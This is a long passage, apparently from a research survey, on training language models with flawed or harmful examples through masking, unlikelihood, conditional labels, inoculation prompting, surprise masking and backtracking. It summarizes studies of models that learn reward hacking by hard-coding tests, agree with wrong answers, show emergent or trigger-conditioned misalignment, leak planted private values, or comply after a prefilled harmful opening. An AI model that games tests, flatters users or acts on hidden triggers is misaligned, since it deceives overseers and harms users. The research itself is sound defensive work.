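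Reinforcement learning has the same problem. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to a question and makes each more or less likely depending on how its reward compares with the group's average. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) finds that the right answers often become only slightly more likely, or even less likely. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a version of GRPO that left out wrong answers raised the probability of right answers more than the standard version did. The thesis advises against dropping wrong answers altogether because they may help the model explore. It recommends deciding token by token which parts to penalize.

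The side effect is easy to see when right and wrong transcripts are almost identical. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes two attempts by a search agent that differed only in the final answer. GRPO rewarded every token of the attempt that answered "North Queensland Cowboys" and penalized every token of the one that answered "North Queensland", including the searches and reasoning they had in common. *FlashREINFORCE* notes that the reward and penalty on the shared tokens partly cancel when both attempts are in the same group, but not when training uses only one attempt per problem.

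*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that read images and text, finds that DPO can keep pushing strongly on rejected answers that were already unlikely ("easy negatives") and so produce the squeezing effect. Agentic-DPO reduces this risk by using the most likely wrong action among the student's proposals as the rejected answer.

Calculations for a single step do not show what happens over a whole training run, so Wang and colleagues took measurements at several points during training. They measured separately whether raising the probability of good answers and lowering that of bad ones moved the model towards the answers it would give at the end. With DPO, on prompts like those in training, raising good answers accounted for most of the movement towards those final answers. On related but unfamiliar prompts, lowering bad answers moved the model away from its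 final answers early in training and towards them later. With GRPO, lowering bad answers mainly counteracted the effect of raising good ones.

These measurements do not show whether the penalties improved accuracy, because a model's eventual answers may be wrong. But when Wang and colleagues used the measurements to adjust the penalties' strength during training, their models did better at reasoning and tool use than models trained with the standard methods.

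## Can flawed examples be kept if they are labelled as flawed?

Unlikelihood training tries to make an error less likely everywhere. A developer can instead let the model learn the error, but tie it to a label that will be absent in use. This is conditional training. It puts a label before each example and trains the model to predict P(text | label), the probability of the text given that label:

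*Correct: 17 × 6 = 102.*

*Contains an error: 17 × 6 = 112.*

Without the labels, both answers would follow the same context, and the model would minimize the loss by giving 112 a probability equal to its share of the data. With the labels, it minimizes the loss by always writing 112 after "Contains an error:" and never after "Correct:". When the model is used, the developer puts "Correct:" in the prompt, or no label if the good examples had none. The model can still write 112, but should only do so after the error label.

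### How an error becomes tied to a label

The loss does not force the model to rely on the label. If every training example of 17 × 6 had the error label and the wrong answer 112, the model could fit the data just as well by writing 112 whether or not the label was present.

Suppose a model chooses only between 112 and 102, and the score of 112 minus the score of 102 is

s = a + b · z

where z is 1 if the error label is present and 0 if it is absent. The probability of 112 is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The number b is the label's influence, and a is what remains without it. A training step on a labelled error raises a and b by the same amount, in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the current probability of 112.

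The table shows what happens if 112 starts with a 1% probability without the label, and training continues until its probability with the label reaches 95%.

| Probability of 112 with the label, before training | Without the label, after training |
|---|---|
| 1% (the label means nothing to the model) | 30% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 90% | 1.4% |

If the label already makes the model write 112, the model has little left to learn from the example, so the error hardly spreads. A meaningless label gives poor protection on its own. Adding unlabelled examples with the right answer would help, because they lower a, and the labelled examples then have to raise b to compensate. Real models have many more ways to fit the data, including ones that depend on a label's wording or position.

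### Control codes, quality tags and failed transcripts

Labelling training text is an older idea than current chatbots. In *CTRL* (2019), Keskar and colleagues trained a language model on text preceded by control codes, which let users choose the style or subject of its output. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues used an automatic score to tag pretraining text as good or bad, then prompted the model with the good tag when generating text. This cut the rate of undesirable output by up to a factor of ten.

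In *Learning from Failure* (2024), Renxi Wang and colleagues kept failed agent transcripts in the fine-tuning data and added a note to each prompt telling the model whether to produce a success or a failure. When using the trained model, they asked for a success. The agents improved on mathematics and question answering.

These methods require someone to sort the examples. More recent work replaces the tags with a plain-language description of the flaw, which a developer can attach to a whole dataset without judging each example.

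### Inoculation prompting

Two groups published this method under the same name in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) add to each training prompt an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, leave the response unchanged, and fine-tune as usual. They remove the instruction when the model is used. In the multiplication example, the training prompt might include "Get this sum wrong", and the response would still be 17 × 6 = 112.

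They tested the method in four settings, with at least five training runs in most cases:

- A 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen 2 base, learned from programs that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. The instruction asked for code that would fail on other inputs. Even when every example cheated, two of four such instructions produced a model that solved more problems than it had before training.
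- A Llama model learned to rate restaurant reviews from data in which every review mentioning ambiance was positive. Telling it to rate those reviews higher recovered most of the accuracy lost to this misleading pattern, with the best instruction.
- A small Gemma model learned from conversations in which the user's arithmetic was always right, which taught it to agree with wrong answers too. Telling it during training that the user was right usually reduced this.
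- Another Qwen model learned from persuasive but abusive Reddit replies. Four of five instructions asking for such replies reduced harassment, compared with only adding a safety instruction in use.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could learn one trait from its training data without learning another if the training prompts asked for the unwanted one. They trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When tested without the instruction, the model answered other questions in English, often still in capitals. In another test, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary training, the model responded in Spanish about 60% of the time. When the instruction was added to the Spanish half, the trained model never did.

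In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In one study, adding a prompt to the training examples that called the model "a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced those answers for three different datasets. But the models still wrote insecure code without the prompt. The prompt had described malice rather than faulty code, so a developer who wants to remove the error itself has to choose a label that describes it.

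### Why stronger prompts protect better

Tan and colleagues suggest that an inoculation prompt makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, which weakens the pressure on the model to change its behaviour in general. The calculation above follows the same logic. A prompt that makes the model more likely to output 112 reduces the loss on 112, and so reduces the pressure to change the model's behaviour in other contexts.

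Wichers and colleagues measured the correlation between how strongly a prompt elicited the behaviour before training and how well it later protected the model. It was 0.57 for hard-coded tests with the Mixtral model, 0.57 for agreement with wrong arithmetic, 0.69 for abusive replies and 0.90 for restaurant reviews. They recommend trying several prompts on the untrained model and choosing the one that elicits the behaviour most strongly.

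Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on writing C#, protected much less. Tan and colleagues also found that a prompt worded much like a successful one, but with no mention of faulty code, did nothing to prevent emergent misalignment. So the benefit cannot come simply from using different prompts in training and in use.

In a separate experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a small model that "Bob" answers in Spanish and "Alice" in capitals, then trained it on capitalized Spanish with the prompt "You are Bob." That prompt kept the Spanish from spreading about as well as a direct request for Spanish did. "You are Alice" was less effective at keeping the capitals from spreading, so teaching a label's meaning in advance is not always enough.

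Elicitation does not fully explain why the instructions work. None of them made Qwen 2 base hard-code any tests before training, yet they protected it from learning to do so. Perhaps it learned to follow the instruction early in fine-tuning, before the habit could generalise. Small changes in wording also had large effects. In the arithmetic setting, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

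### Longer training and greater compliance

Preliminary experiments by Wichers and colleagues suggest that protection weakens with longer training, for both hard-coded tests and abusive replies. They think training may override the model's original understanding of the prompt. The calculation above gives another possible reason. If the probability of 112 with the label is 90% before training, its probability without the label is 1.4% when training stops at 95% with the label, 3% at 99%, and 10% at 99.9%.

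Inoculated training may also make a model follow bad instructions more readily, as it did for two of the six models Wichers and colleagues tested. After inoculated training on hard-coded tests, Qwen 2.5 base cheated more when told to and complied with more harmful requests of other kinds. Wichers and colleagues suggest adding examples in which the model refuses such requests.

Inoculation can also weaken traits the developer wants. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, the Spanish prompt made GPT-4.1 use capitals less often, but it did not have this effect on a smaller Qwen model. Labelling clean data as flawed seems less harmful. When Wichers and colleagues did this, they found no significant loss on the main tasks, but the model trained on Reddit replies became worse at following instructions.

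Anthropic used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026).

### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

A behaviour tied to a label stays in the model, and other text may also trigger it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with about 3,000 harmless examples. When asked for its name in the same format as those answers, the model said Hitler 31% of the time. They then repeated the training ten times with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." Without that prompt, seven of the ten models said Hitler at most 1% of the time.

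In the nine runs where inoculation worked, restoring the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%, above the original 31%. The model also gave the name when told the opposite, never to adopt unexpected characters. The prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some of the models but produced the name 90% of the time in others. With a different inoculation prompt, only prompts very similar to it brought the behaviour back.

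Labels can also arise by accident. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversation, without inoculation. The model gave almost no harmful answers to standard questions, but when they asked for answers formatted as a Python string, 22.3% were harmful, because the format of the flawed examples had become a label. The same could happen if most of the errors in a set of transcripts involve one tool or one type of task.

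The problem is smaller when the flawed examples are ones the model would have produced anyway. Dubiński and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, then trained it on those answers with the same prompt. When they used that prompt with unrelated questions, 11.6% of the model's answers were harmful, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's wrong answers. Prompts with a similar or opposite meaning no longer had any effect. But for one of the three models they tested, training on its own answers did not help.

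*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a way to predict which prompts will revive a behaviour. In tests with Qwen2.5 models, the strongest triggers put the model in an internal state close to the one it had during inoculated training. The closeness of these states predicted the effect better than similarity of wording or meaning did. This is a correlation, so it does not show that the internal state causes the behaviour to return.

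### Leaving the clean examples unlabelled

Standard inoculation puts the same prompt on every example, so the training data contains no good behaviour without that prompt. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) instead uses stratified inoculation, in which a small group of examples known to be clean gets a variety of harmless prompts, and sometimes prompts that explicitly forbid the flaw. The remaining examples get the inoculation prompt.

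In the main experiments, only 5% of the examples were clean, but the researchers repeated them until they made up 25% of training. Across six combinations of models and traits, the models showed the unwanted trait without being asked less often than they did after standard inoculation, and they kept more of the wanted trait. Standard inoculation with the same repetition helped less, so the different prompts also contributed.

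Labelling flawed examples as clean made the flaw much more common when the model was used, but the reverse mistake made little difference. This suggests labelling every doubtful transcript as flawed when the critic is imperfect. The critic that Slinko and colleagues used missed 72% of harmful steps, so the transcripts it passed would make a poor clean group.

Putting clean examples under the inoculation prompt even had an advantage. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced up to half of the flawed responses under that prompt with clean ones, the model's tendency to show the flaw on request fell roughly in line with the share of flawed responses that remained. The model's error rate again moved towards that of its data, this time within the labelled context.

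### Labels that users cannot type

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) use a low-rank adapter instead of an English instruction. They train this adapter only to produce the unwanted behaviour, then freeze it and attach it to the model while a second adapter learns from the flawed data. Since the first adapter already produces the flaw, the second has less need to learn it. After training, they discard the first adapter and keep the second.

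The adapter works even when no prompt can elicit the flaw. In one test, the training answers were in French, encoded with a cipher the model did not know. The developers wanted the model to learn the French but not the cipher. The adapter prevented the model from learning the cipher, but an inoculation prompt could not, because the model was unable to use the cipher on request. A random adapter of the same size had almost no effect in the main experiments, so the adapter has to contain the unwanted behaviour.

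In three tests with prompts that resembled or contradicted an inoculation prompt, the basic adapter method created no new triggers, but it kept less of the wanted behaviour than inoculation prompting did. Two versions with adjustable adapters kept more of it, but they suppressed the unwanted behaviour less and created some triggers. Riché and colleagues caution that, averaged over nine setups, the results are too uncertain to show how much better the adapters are than other methods.

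Africa and Holmes use a new word as the label, which they add to the vocabulary as a single token. They freeze the rest of the model and train the token's internal representation on about a thousand pairs of answers with and without the flaw, until the model associates the word with the flaw. They then use the word for stratified inoculation and delete it before release. If a user types the same characters, the model receives ordinary tokens instead.

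The table shows their results for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better. The first three columns measure the flaw when nobody asks for it, and the others measure it when a user types the English label or a close variant. In the reward-hacking row, the last three columns show harmful answers to general questions.

| Unwanted behaviour | Ordinary training | English label | Learned word | Label typed: before training | Label typed: English label | Label typed: learned word |
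|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 78.4 | 16.9 | 15.4 | 12.0 | 14.7 | 1.6 |
| Hard-coded tests | 96.3 | 4.9 | 4.4 | 31.5 | 75.6 | 29.7 |
| Agreeing with wrong arithmetic | 29.8 | 17.7 | 27.4 | 51 | 50.3 | 61.5 |
| Harassment | 24.7 | 18.2 | 20.2 | 59 | 25.4 | 50.0 |

For hard-coded tests, the English label protected well against cheating in normal use, but the model cheated much more when someone typed the label. The learned word protected equally well, and typing the English label then had about the same effect as before training. The learned word did little to stop the model from agreeing with wrong arithmetic, and when users asked for harassment, the model responded worse after training with the learned word than with the English label.

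Removing the word hides the behaviour without deleting it. Africa and Holmes used the parameters of three models to search for a prompt that would restore dangerous sports advice, and they succeeded on two. An attacker who downloaded a model's weights could do the same.

### A marker excluded from the loss

A model can also learn what a new word means from documents. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents describing AI systems that behave badly only in a mode named by a new marker word. They then fine-tuned the model on dangerous medical, financial and sports advice, using a system prompt that put it in that mode.

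Without the marker, the model gave bad advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model fine-tuned with the same prompts but not trained on the documents. On other tests of harmful behaviour, the rates were 17% and 41%. Ordinary inoculation prompting prevented more bad advice and did about as well on the other tests.

English words similar to the marker still brought the behaviour back:

| Mode named in the system prompt | Bad advice | Other harmful behaviour |
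|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 17% |
| Sandbox | 38% | 27% |
| Simulation | 43% | 33% |
| Quarantine | 51% | 37% |

O'Brien and colleagues excluded the marker from the loss on the documents, so the model read it as context but never learned to write it. An otherwise identical model trained with the marker included in the loss was markedly less safe than the first when prompted without the marker, and they could not explain why.

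The difference must have arisen during training on the documents. The marker did not appear in the general fine-tuning data, and in the bad-advice data it appeared only in the system prompt, which the loss excluded for both models. Even so, both models were equally safe until they were trained on the bad advice. Perhaps a model trained to write the marker can more easily act as though it were present, but the researchers did not test this.

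*Shifting the Gradient* (2026) also finds that including the label, in this case an inoculation prompt, in the loss made the method more strongly suppress traits that occurred together in the data. That experiment used English prompts during fine-tuning rather than a new word in documents, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

### Labels that describe the evaluator

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) labels the source of feedback instead of the flaw. The label describes an imperfect evaluator during training and a better one when the model is used. The model never encountered the better evaluator in training, so it has to extrapolate.

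In a small experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on political articles with four degrees of progressive or conservative bias, each labelled correctly. When asked for unbiased articles, it was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% after training without labels and 49.4% with shuffled labels. But the original model had scored 82.0%, so the labels prevented less than half of the damage from the biased data.

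The other experiment used reinforcement learning on one-digit sums. The reward often favoured agreeing with users who were wrong, and a label indicated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When the label indicated a strict evaluator, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% without labels. The effect did not appear in three of nine training runs. Harris and colleagues present both experiments as proofs of concept.

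### Verdicts that come after the error

All these labels come before the flawed text. A correction such as "That is wrong" comes after it, too late to reduce how strongly training pushes the model towards 112.

The experiments with unmasked corrections therefore tested verdicts that came after the error, not labels that came before it. Neither Ye and colleagues' "back" token nor the game master's objections in Fu and colleagues' text games reliably prevented the harm from imitating the error.

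O'Brien and colleagues' documents contain both kinds of label. A typical document names the special mode, shows a harmful answer, and ends with a researcher's note explaining what was wrong. Their results therefore cannot separate the effects of the note and the opening label. The rate of bad advice was lowest, at 26%, with 300 million tokens of these documents, and rose to 38% with 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the harmful examples may have begun to outweigh the statements limiting them to the special mode, and cite research on "negation neglect", the finding that models struggle to learn negated and conditional statements from documents.

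Labelling an error in the context can also fail to stop a model from repeating it at inference time. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested six small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) after a failed tool call. Seeing the call and its failure message raised the probability of repeating the call from 0.06 to 0.54, measured over a fixed set of options. Replacing the exact call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. These tests involved no training, and larger models may respond differently.

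Since a developer has the whole transcript before training begins, it is possible to move the verdict in front of the error:

*The next answer is wrong. 17 × 6 = 112. That is wrong. 17 × 6 = 102.*

From the first sentence, the model can now learn to tie 112 to a label. But the label is also in the context when the model learns to object, so the model might learn to notice an error only after a warning that it will never get in use. The inoculation experiments show that some traits can carry over without the label while others stay tied to it, but they did not test an error together with its correction.

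## Does masking work for harmful text as well as for mistakes?

Some training text is unwanted because it is toxic, private or dangerous, even if it contains no mistakes. A developer can mask it in the same way, so that the model reads it as context without being trained to write it. The model may need to understand such text. For example, a model that moderates comments has to recognize abuse, and deleting all abuse from its training data could make it worse at this.

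Reproducing harmful text even once can also do harm, whatever the model writes next. A model that writes 112 and then corrects it to 102 has solved the problem, but apologizing after writing someone's password doesn't undo the disclosure.

Good repairs can make up for frequent mistakes, but not for disclosures. If readers see everything the model writes, the fraction of responses that disclose something is the first-error rate e, however high the recognition and repair rates are. Someone looking for a secret can ask many times, and the chance of at least one disclosure in n attempts is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. For 128 attempts, that is 72% even if e is 1%.

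### Recognizing toxic text without writing it

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, tested masking on toxic Reddit comments. In their method, SLUNG, a classifier labels the high-risk parts of each document, and the loss treats those tokens differently:

L = − Σₜ [ (1 − hₜ) · log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) + hₜ · fₜ ]

Here hₜ is 1 for a high-risk token and 0 for any other. The masked version sets fₜ to 0, and the other version sets it to the unlikelihood penalty log(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. In both versions, the high-risk tokens stay in the context, so the model can use a toxic comment to predict the harmless reply.

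The researchers took a nearly finished 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, whose developers had filtered toxic text out of its training data. They repeated the last 4 billion tokens of its pretraining with 212 million tokens of Reddit documents mixed in. All of the documents had failed OLMo's toxicity filter, though many of their sentences were harmless. The table shows what each model did with the Reddit sentences.

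| Model | Not toxic (97 million tokens) | Possibly toxic (81 million) | Definitely toxic (34 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original OLMo | absent | absent | absent |
| Filtered | trained on | removed | removed |
| Ordinary training | trained on | trained on | trained on |
| SLUNG, masked | trained on | masked | masked |
| SLUNG, unlikelihood | trained on | trained on | penalized |

To measure generation, they had each model continue 2,000 prompts with greedy decoding and used an automatic scorer to rate the toxicity of the results. To measure understanding, they trained a probe on the model's internal representations of 8,000 comments and tested whether it could tell toxic comments from harmless ones in another 2,000.

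The model given ordinary training wrote by far the most toxic text. The original OLMo wrote the least, but its representations were the worst at separating toxic comments from harmless ones, and training it on only the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve them. Models trained with either version of SLUNG separated the comments better than the ordinarily trained model and wrote less toxic text. The pattern persisted after the researchers fine-tuned the models to follow instructions.

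Masking did not fully remove the toxic text's influence on the model's output. In shorter runs with 20 to 320 million tokens of toxic documents, more toxic data improved understanding but also made the output of models trained with masking somewhat more toxic, though the rise was much smaller than with ordinary training. The rise could come from toxic sentences that the classifier missed, or from masked tokens' indirect effects on the rest of the model.

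The unlikelihood penalty also made the model worse at predicting harmless text. Its perplexity on unseen, non-toxic Reddit documents was 17.9, compared with 17.1 for masking and 17.2 for filtering. Wang and colleagues had already limited the penalty to definitely toxic sentences, because penalizing the doubtful ones made the model slightly worse.

These measurements leave some risks untested. Greedy decoding can hide toxic continuations that have become more likely but are still not the most likely. The probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model would use it to respond well to an abusive user. Wang and colleagues leave resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) to future work.

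### Facts without names

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained OLMo on facts about invented authors while masking or penalizing the authors' names. They wanted a model to learn from copyrighted or otherwise sensitive text without repeating certain parts of it. They trained the model only on the answers from a question-and-answer set, then tested it with the questions.

| Training | Answers with an author's name | Fully correct | Some correct information |
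|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Names penalized | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The untrained model often copied the name from the question. After masked training, the model usually wrote "she" or "he" instead, though nothing penalized it for using the name. This is probably because only the alternatives counted as targets, as when a mask covers every 112.

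Masking reduced the number of fully correct answers by about a quarter. The experiment is also a weak test of secrecy, because the questions usually supplied the name. It shows that a model can learn to avoid repeating a name, but it does not show whether an attacker could extract a name the model had memorized.

### When understanding is itself the danger

Although it is useful for a model to understand insults, a model that understands how to make a weapon may be dangerous even if it was never trained to write the instructions. A developer may therefore want to keep text containing dangerous knowledge out of the context as well as out of the loss.

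*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared the two approaches, using medical text as a harmless stand-in for harmful text. Rathi and Radford pretrained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text and used a classifier to mark the medical tokens. One version masked those tokens. Another also replaced each of them with a placeholder, so that they never appeared in the model's input. A third removed whole documents.

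Replacing tokens impaired models' prediction of medical text far more than filtering out whole documents did. An unfiltered model could match the largest token-replacement model on this text with about 1/7,000 of its training compute, compared with about 1/30 for whole-document filtering.

The models still learned something from masked text. To imitate an attacker with access to the weights, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the largest models on medical papers until they predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model. The model trained with replacement needed about four times as much text to reach that level as the one trained with masking, apparently because masking had left the medical tokens in the model's input.

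The models that never saw the medical tokens could still recognize medical questions. After being trained to refuse these questions, they refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and refused few ordinary requests. The masked models refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model.

This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that a model must read toxic text to recognize it. Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model can recognize medical text because it is unfamiliar, whereas toxic comments use words that also appear in harmless text. The models without medical training were indeed worse at the finer task of telling neurology from infectious disease.

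### Masking what surprises a model

Both methods need a classifier that knows what to look for. Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Surprise Masking*, instead use the probabilities that a language model gives to the text. A public model that has never seen a particular password will usually give it a low probability. The procedure has four steps:

1. A reference model that has not trained on the private data computes the loss of each token.
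2. A program averages the loss over every run of four consecutive tokens and selects the runs whose average reaches a threshold.
3. It masks a token if it has selected all four runs that contain that token.
4. It also masks exact copies of the selected text elsewhere in the same user's data.

Developers choose the threshold with a small labelled sample. They fix the masks before training, and the masked tokens stay in the context.

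Training has the strongest effect on tokens with low probabilities, so this method removes the tokens the model would learn most from. That helps with passwords, but useful new information can be just as surprising. In the multiplication transcript, 112 had a loss of 4.61 and "That is wrong." had a loss of 3.00. A threshold of 4 applied to single tokens would mask only the error, while a threshold of 2.5 would also mask the correction.

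Tyagi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 11,250 coding conversations, using the original version of the model as the reference model. They had planted 100 invented private values (usernames, folder paths, account numbers and recovery codes) in the data, each in 100 conversations. To test for leaks, they gave the trained model about the first three quarters of each value and sampled 128 continuations at temperature 1. They counted a value as extracted if any continuation closely matched the hidden part.

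| Private text masked | Extracted in one attempt | Extracted in 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7% | 66.3% |
| 59% | 22.3% | 32.7% |
| 79% | 15.3% | 21.3% |
| 95% | 2.3% | 5.3% |
| 98% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| All, using the known locations | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The 98% row is an average of two training runs, and including a third changes its last figure to 2.3%. Masking did not harm the model's programming. With masking at the strictest threshold, the model solved 66.9% of the test tasks within five attempts, compared with 60.6% without masking, though these scores are noisy. Masking the same number of tokens at random left at least 66% of the values extractable.

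Dropping every conversation that contained a selected token protected the values equally well, with 2.0% extracted, but the model then solved only 28.0% of the tasks. Only 293 conversations remained, and the model trained on each about 77 times. Hiding the selected tokens from later text, in addition to masking them, did not help further in the only run with this setup, where the extraction rate was 4.0%.

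The method also reduced imitation of personal coding habits, such as unnecessary semicolons, which could reveal who wrote a program. These habits appeared in 23.6% of test tasks after ordinary training and 1.3% after masking. A stricter threshold reduced this to 0.8%, but cut the share of tasks solved from 38.3% to 20.6%.

### What surprise does not detect

At the strictest threshold, the attack extracted none of the usernames, folder paths or recovery codes, but it extracted close matches for 9.3% of the account numbers. It did not extract any private value exactly, though a nearly complete account number may be enough to cause harm.

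Private information is often unsurprising because names, dates and places follow familiar patterns. Several harmless facts can also identify a person when combined. On a large collection of text with 82 kinds of personal information, the method's F1 score was at most 0.29, compared with 0.79 for a detector trained for the task. F1 combines the share of private characters found with the share of flagged characters that were private, and has a maximum of 1.

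Surprise detects some kinds of bad text much better than others. Tyagi and colleagues measured how often it ranked a randomly chosen bad example above a good one, where guessing would give 50%. The rate was 89% for unsafe medical advice, but only 66% for insecure code and 50% for fabricated citations. Mistakes in an agent's transcript often look ordinary, so surprise would be a poor way to find many of them.

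Tyagi and colleagues also warn that the method does not formally guarantee privacy. A model could still learn a masked value from its context or from unmasked copies.

### Refusing after an unsafe beginning

When a user asks for something harmful, the best response is usually to refuse immediately. But a model may start to comply, especially if an attacker supplies the first words of its answer. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) proposed fine-tuning models on responses that begin by complying and then refuse.

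Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that Llama-2-7B-Chat's safety training mainly affected the first few tokens of its answers. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, attacks succeeded 42.1% of the time.

Each of the 256 recovery examples contained a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, training used only the request and the refusal. Otherwise, it inserted the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer before the refusal, and the loss covered the refusal but not those tokens. Training also included ordinary requests to preserve the model's other abilities.

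| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Varied sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Qi and colleagues did not count unsafe beginnings separately. In the last attack, the model writes its own beginning, so the improvement means that it began unsafely less often, recovered more often, or both. The examples without a harmful beginning trained it to refuse at once, which masking alone does not do.

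### Withdrawing unsafe text

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to write a special reset token after an unsafe beginning and then start again. The model can still read the discarded text, but the software removes it before the user sees the response.

During fine-tuning, they left the unsafe beginning out of the loss so that the model would not become more likely to produce it. Fine-tuning alone had little effect. On a set of harmful prompts, their 8-billion-parameter Llama model used the reset token only 0.2% of the time, and unsafe responses fell from 5.3% to 4.8%.

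Most of the improvement came from a second stage that used DPO. One kind of pair preferred an unsafe beginning followed by a reset and a safe answer over the same beginning followed by more unsafe text. Let u be the shared beginning, v its unsafe continuation and s the reset with the safe answer. The difference in log probability that DPO increases is

log π(u, s) − log π(u, v) = log π(s | u) − log π(v | u)

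The probability of u cancels out, so these pairs don't directly change it. The comparison model was trained on pairs of complete safe and unsafe answers, which do make unsafe beginnings less likely. The reset method loses that effect but trains the model to recover from them.

After both stages, 1.5% of the Llama model's final responses were unsafe, versus 5.2% of the comparison model's. The Llama model reset on 49.9% of the prompts. When Zhang and colleagues made resets much less likely, about 3% of its responses were unsafe, still below the comparison model's rate. So training probably did not make the model more likely to begin a response unsafely, and most of its resets must have been unnecessary. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests.

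In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) instead train a model to name a category of harm and the number of tokens to delete. They insert harmful passages into safe answers and fine-tune the model on the deletion command and the safe continuation, but not on the harmful passage. They then use reinforcement learning to train the model on violations in its own responses.

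A response that was safe throughout and one that the model corrected successfully both earn a reward of 1. A failed correction earns −0.2, and a violation left in place earns −1. If a model notices 90% of its violations and repairs 90% of those, an unsafe beginning lowers its expected reward by only about 0.31, compared with 2 if it never withdrew anything. Sel and colleagues do not describe excluding withdrawn text from the reinforcement learning update, so a successful correction could reinforce the unsafe text before it. They do mention that developers can add a penalty when a model repeats violations from the fine-tuning data.

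After this training, one model's attack success rate on a set of harmful requests was 1%, compared with 24% for the original model and 22% after reinforcement learning without withdrawals. When the researchers blocked the deletion commands, the rate rose to 18%. This suggests that the model began unsafe responses somewhat less often, but that most of its safety came from withdrawing them.

### Unsafe reasoning before a safe answer

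In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied recovery training to models that reason before they answer. For half of the safety prompts, they started the model's reasoning with up to 500 words from a less safe model. They then used reinforcement learning to reward safe final answers, excluding the inserted words from the updates. They also inserted overcautious reasoning for some harmless requests, so that the model would learn to overcome that too.

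An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with inserted reasoning gave safe answers to 98.7% of harmful requests when its reasoning began with unsafe text, compared with 79.2% after the same training without inserted reasoning. On a set of jailbreaks tested with no inserted reasoning, the rate rose from 72.9% to 88.8%. The model also became more helpful on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

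The model did worse when every harmful prompt in training was followed by reasoning that began unsafely than when only some were. Peng and colleagues conclude that it had not learned to start reasoning safely by itself. They scored only the final answer and did not count how often the model's own reasoning began unsafely. Scoring only the answer is suitable if nobody sees the reasoning, but it misses dangerous instructions in reasoning that a user can read.

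*A2D* (2025) trains diffusion language models, which fill in blanks in any order, to output an end-of-text token wherever a blank falls inside a harmful answer. The model therefore never trains on writing the harmful words, but it still learns what to write in their place, which masking alone would not teach it.

### Corrected mistakes and withdrawn disclosures

A mask that misses most mistakes can still be useful, as it was for Slinko and colleagues' coding agent, but a mask meant to protect secrets has to catch much more. In Tyagi and colleagues' experiment, masking 59% of the private text still left a third of the values extractable.

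Withdrawing harmful text protects people only if they never see it. Sel and colleagues suggest holding back a few tokens so the software can remove a violation before it appears. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on harmful prompts, users would have waited about a second longer for the first visible word. But someone who runs the model on their own computer can read the withdrawn text or block the reset token. An agent that has already sent the text in a message also cannot take it back by deleting it from its output.

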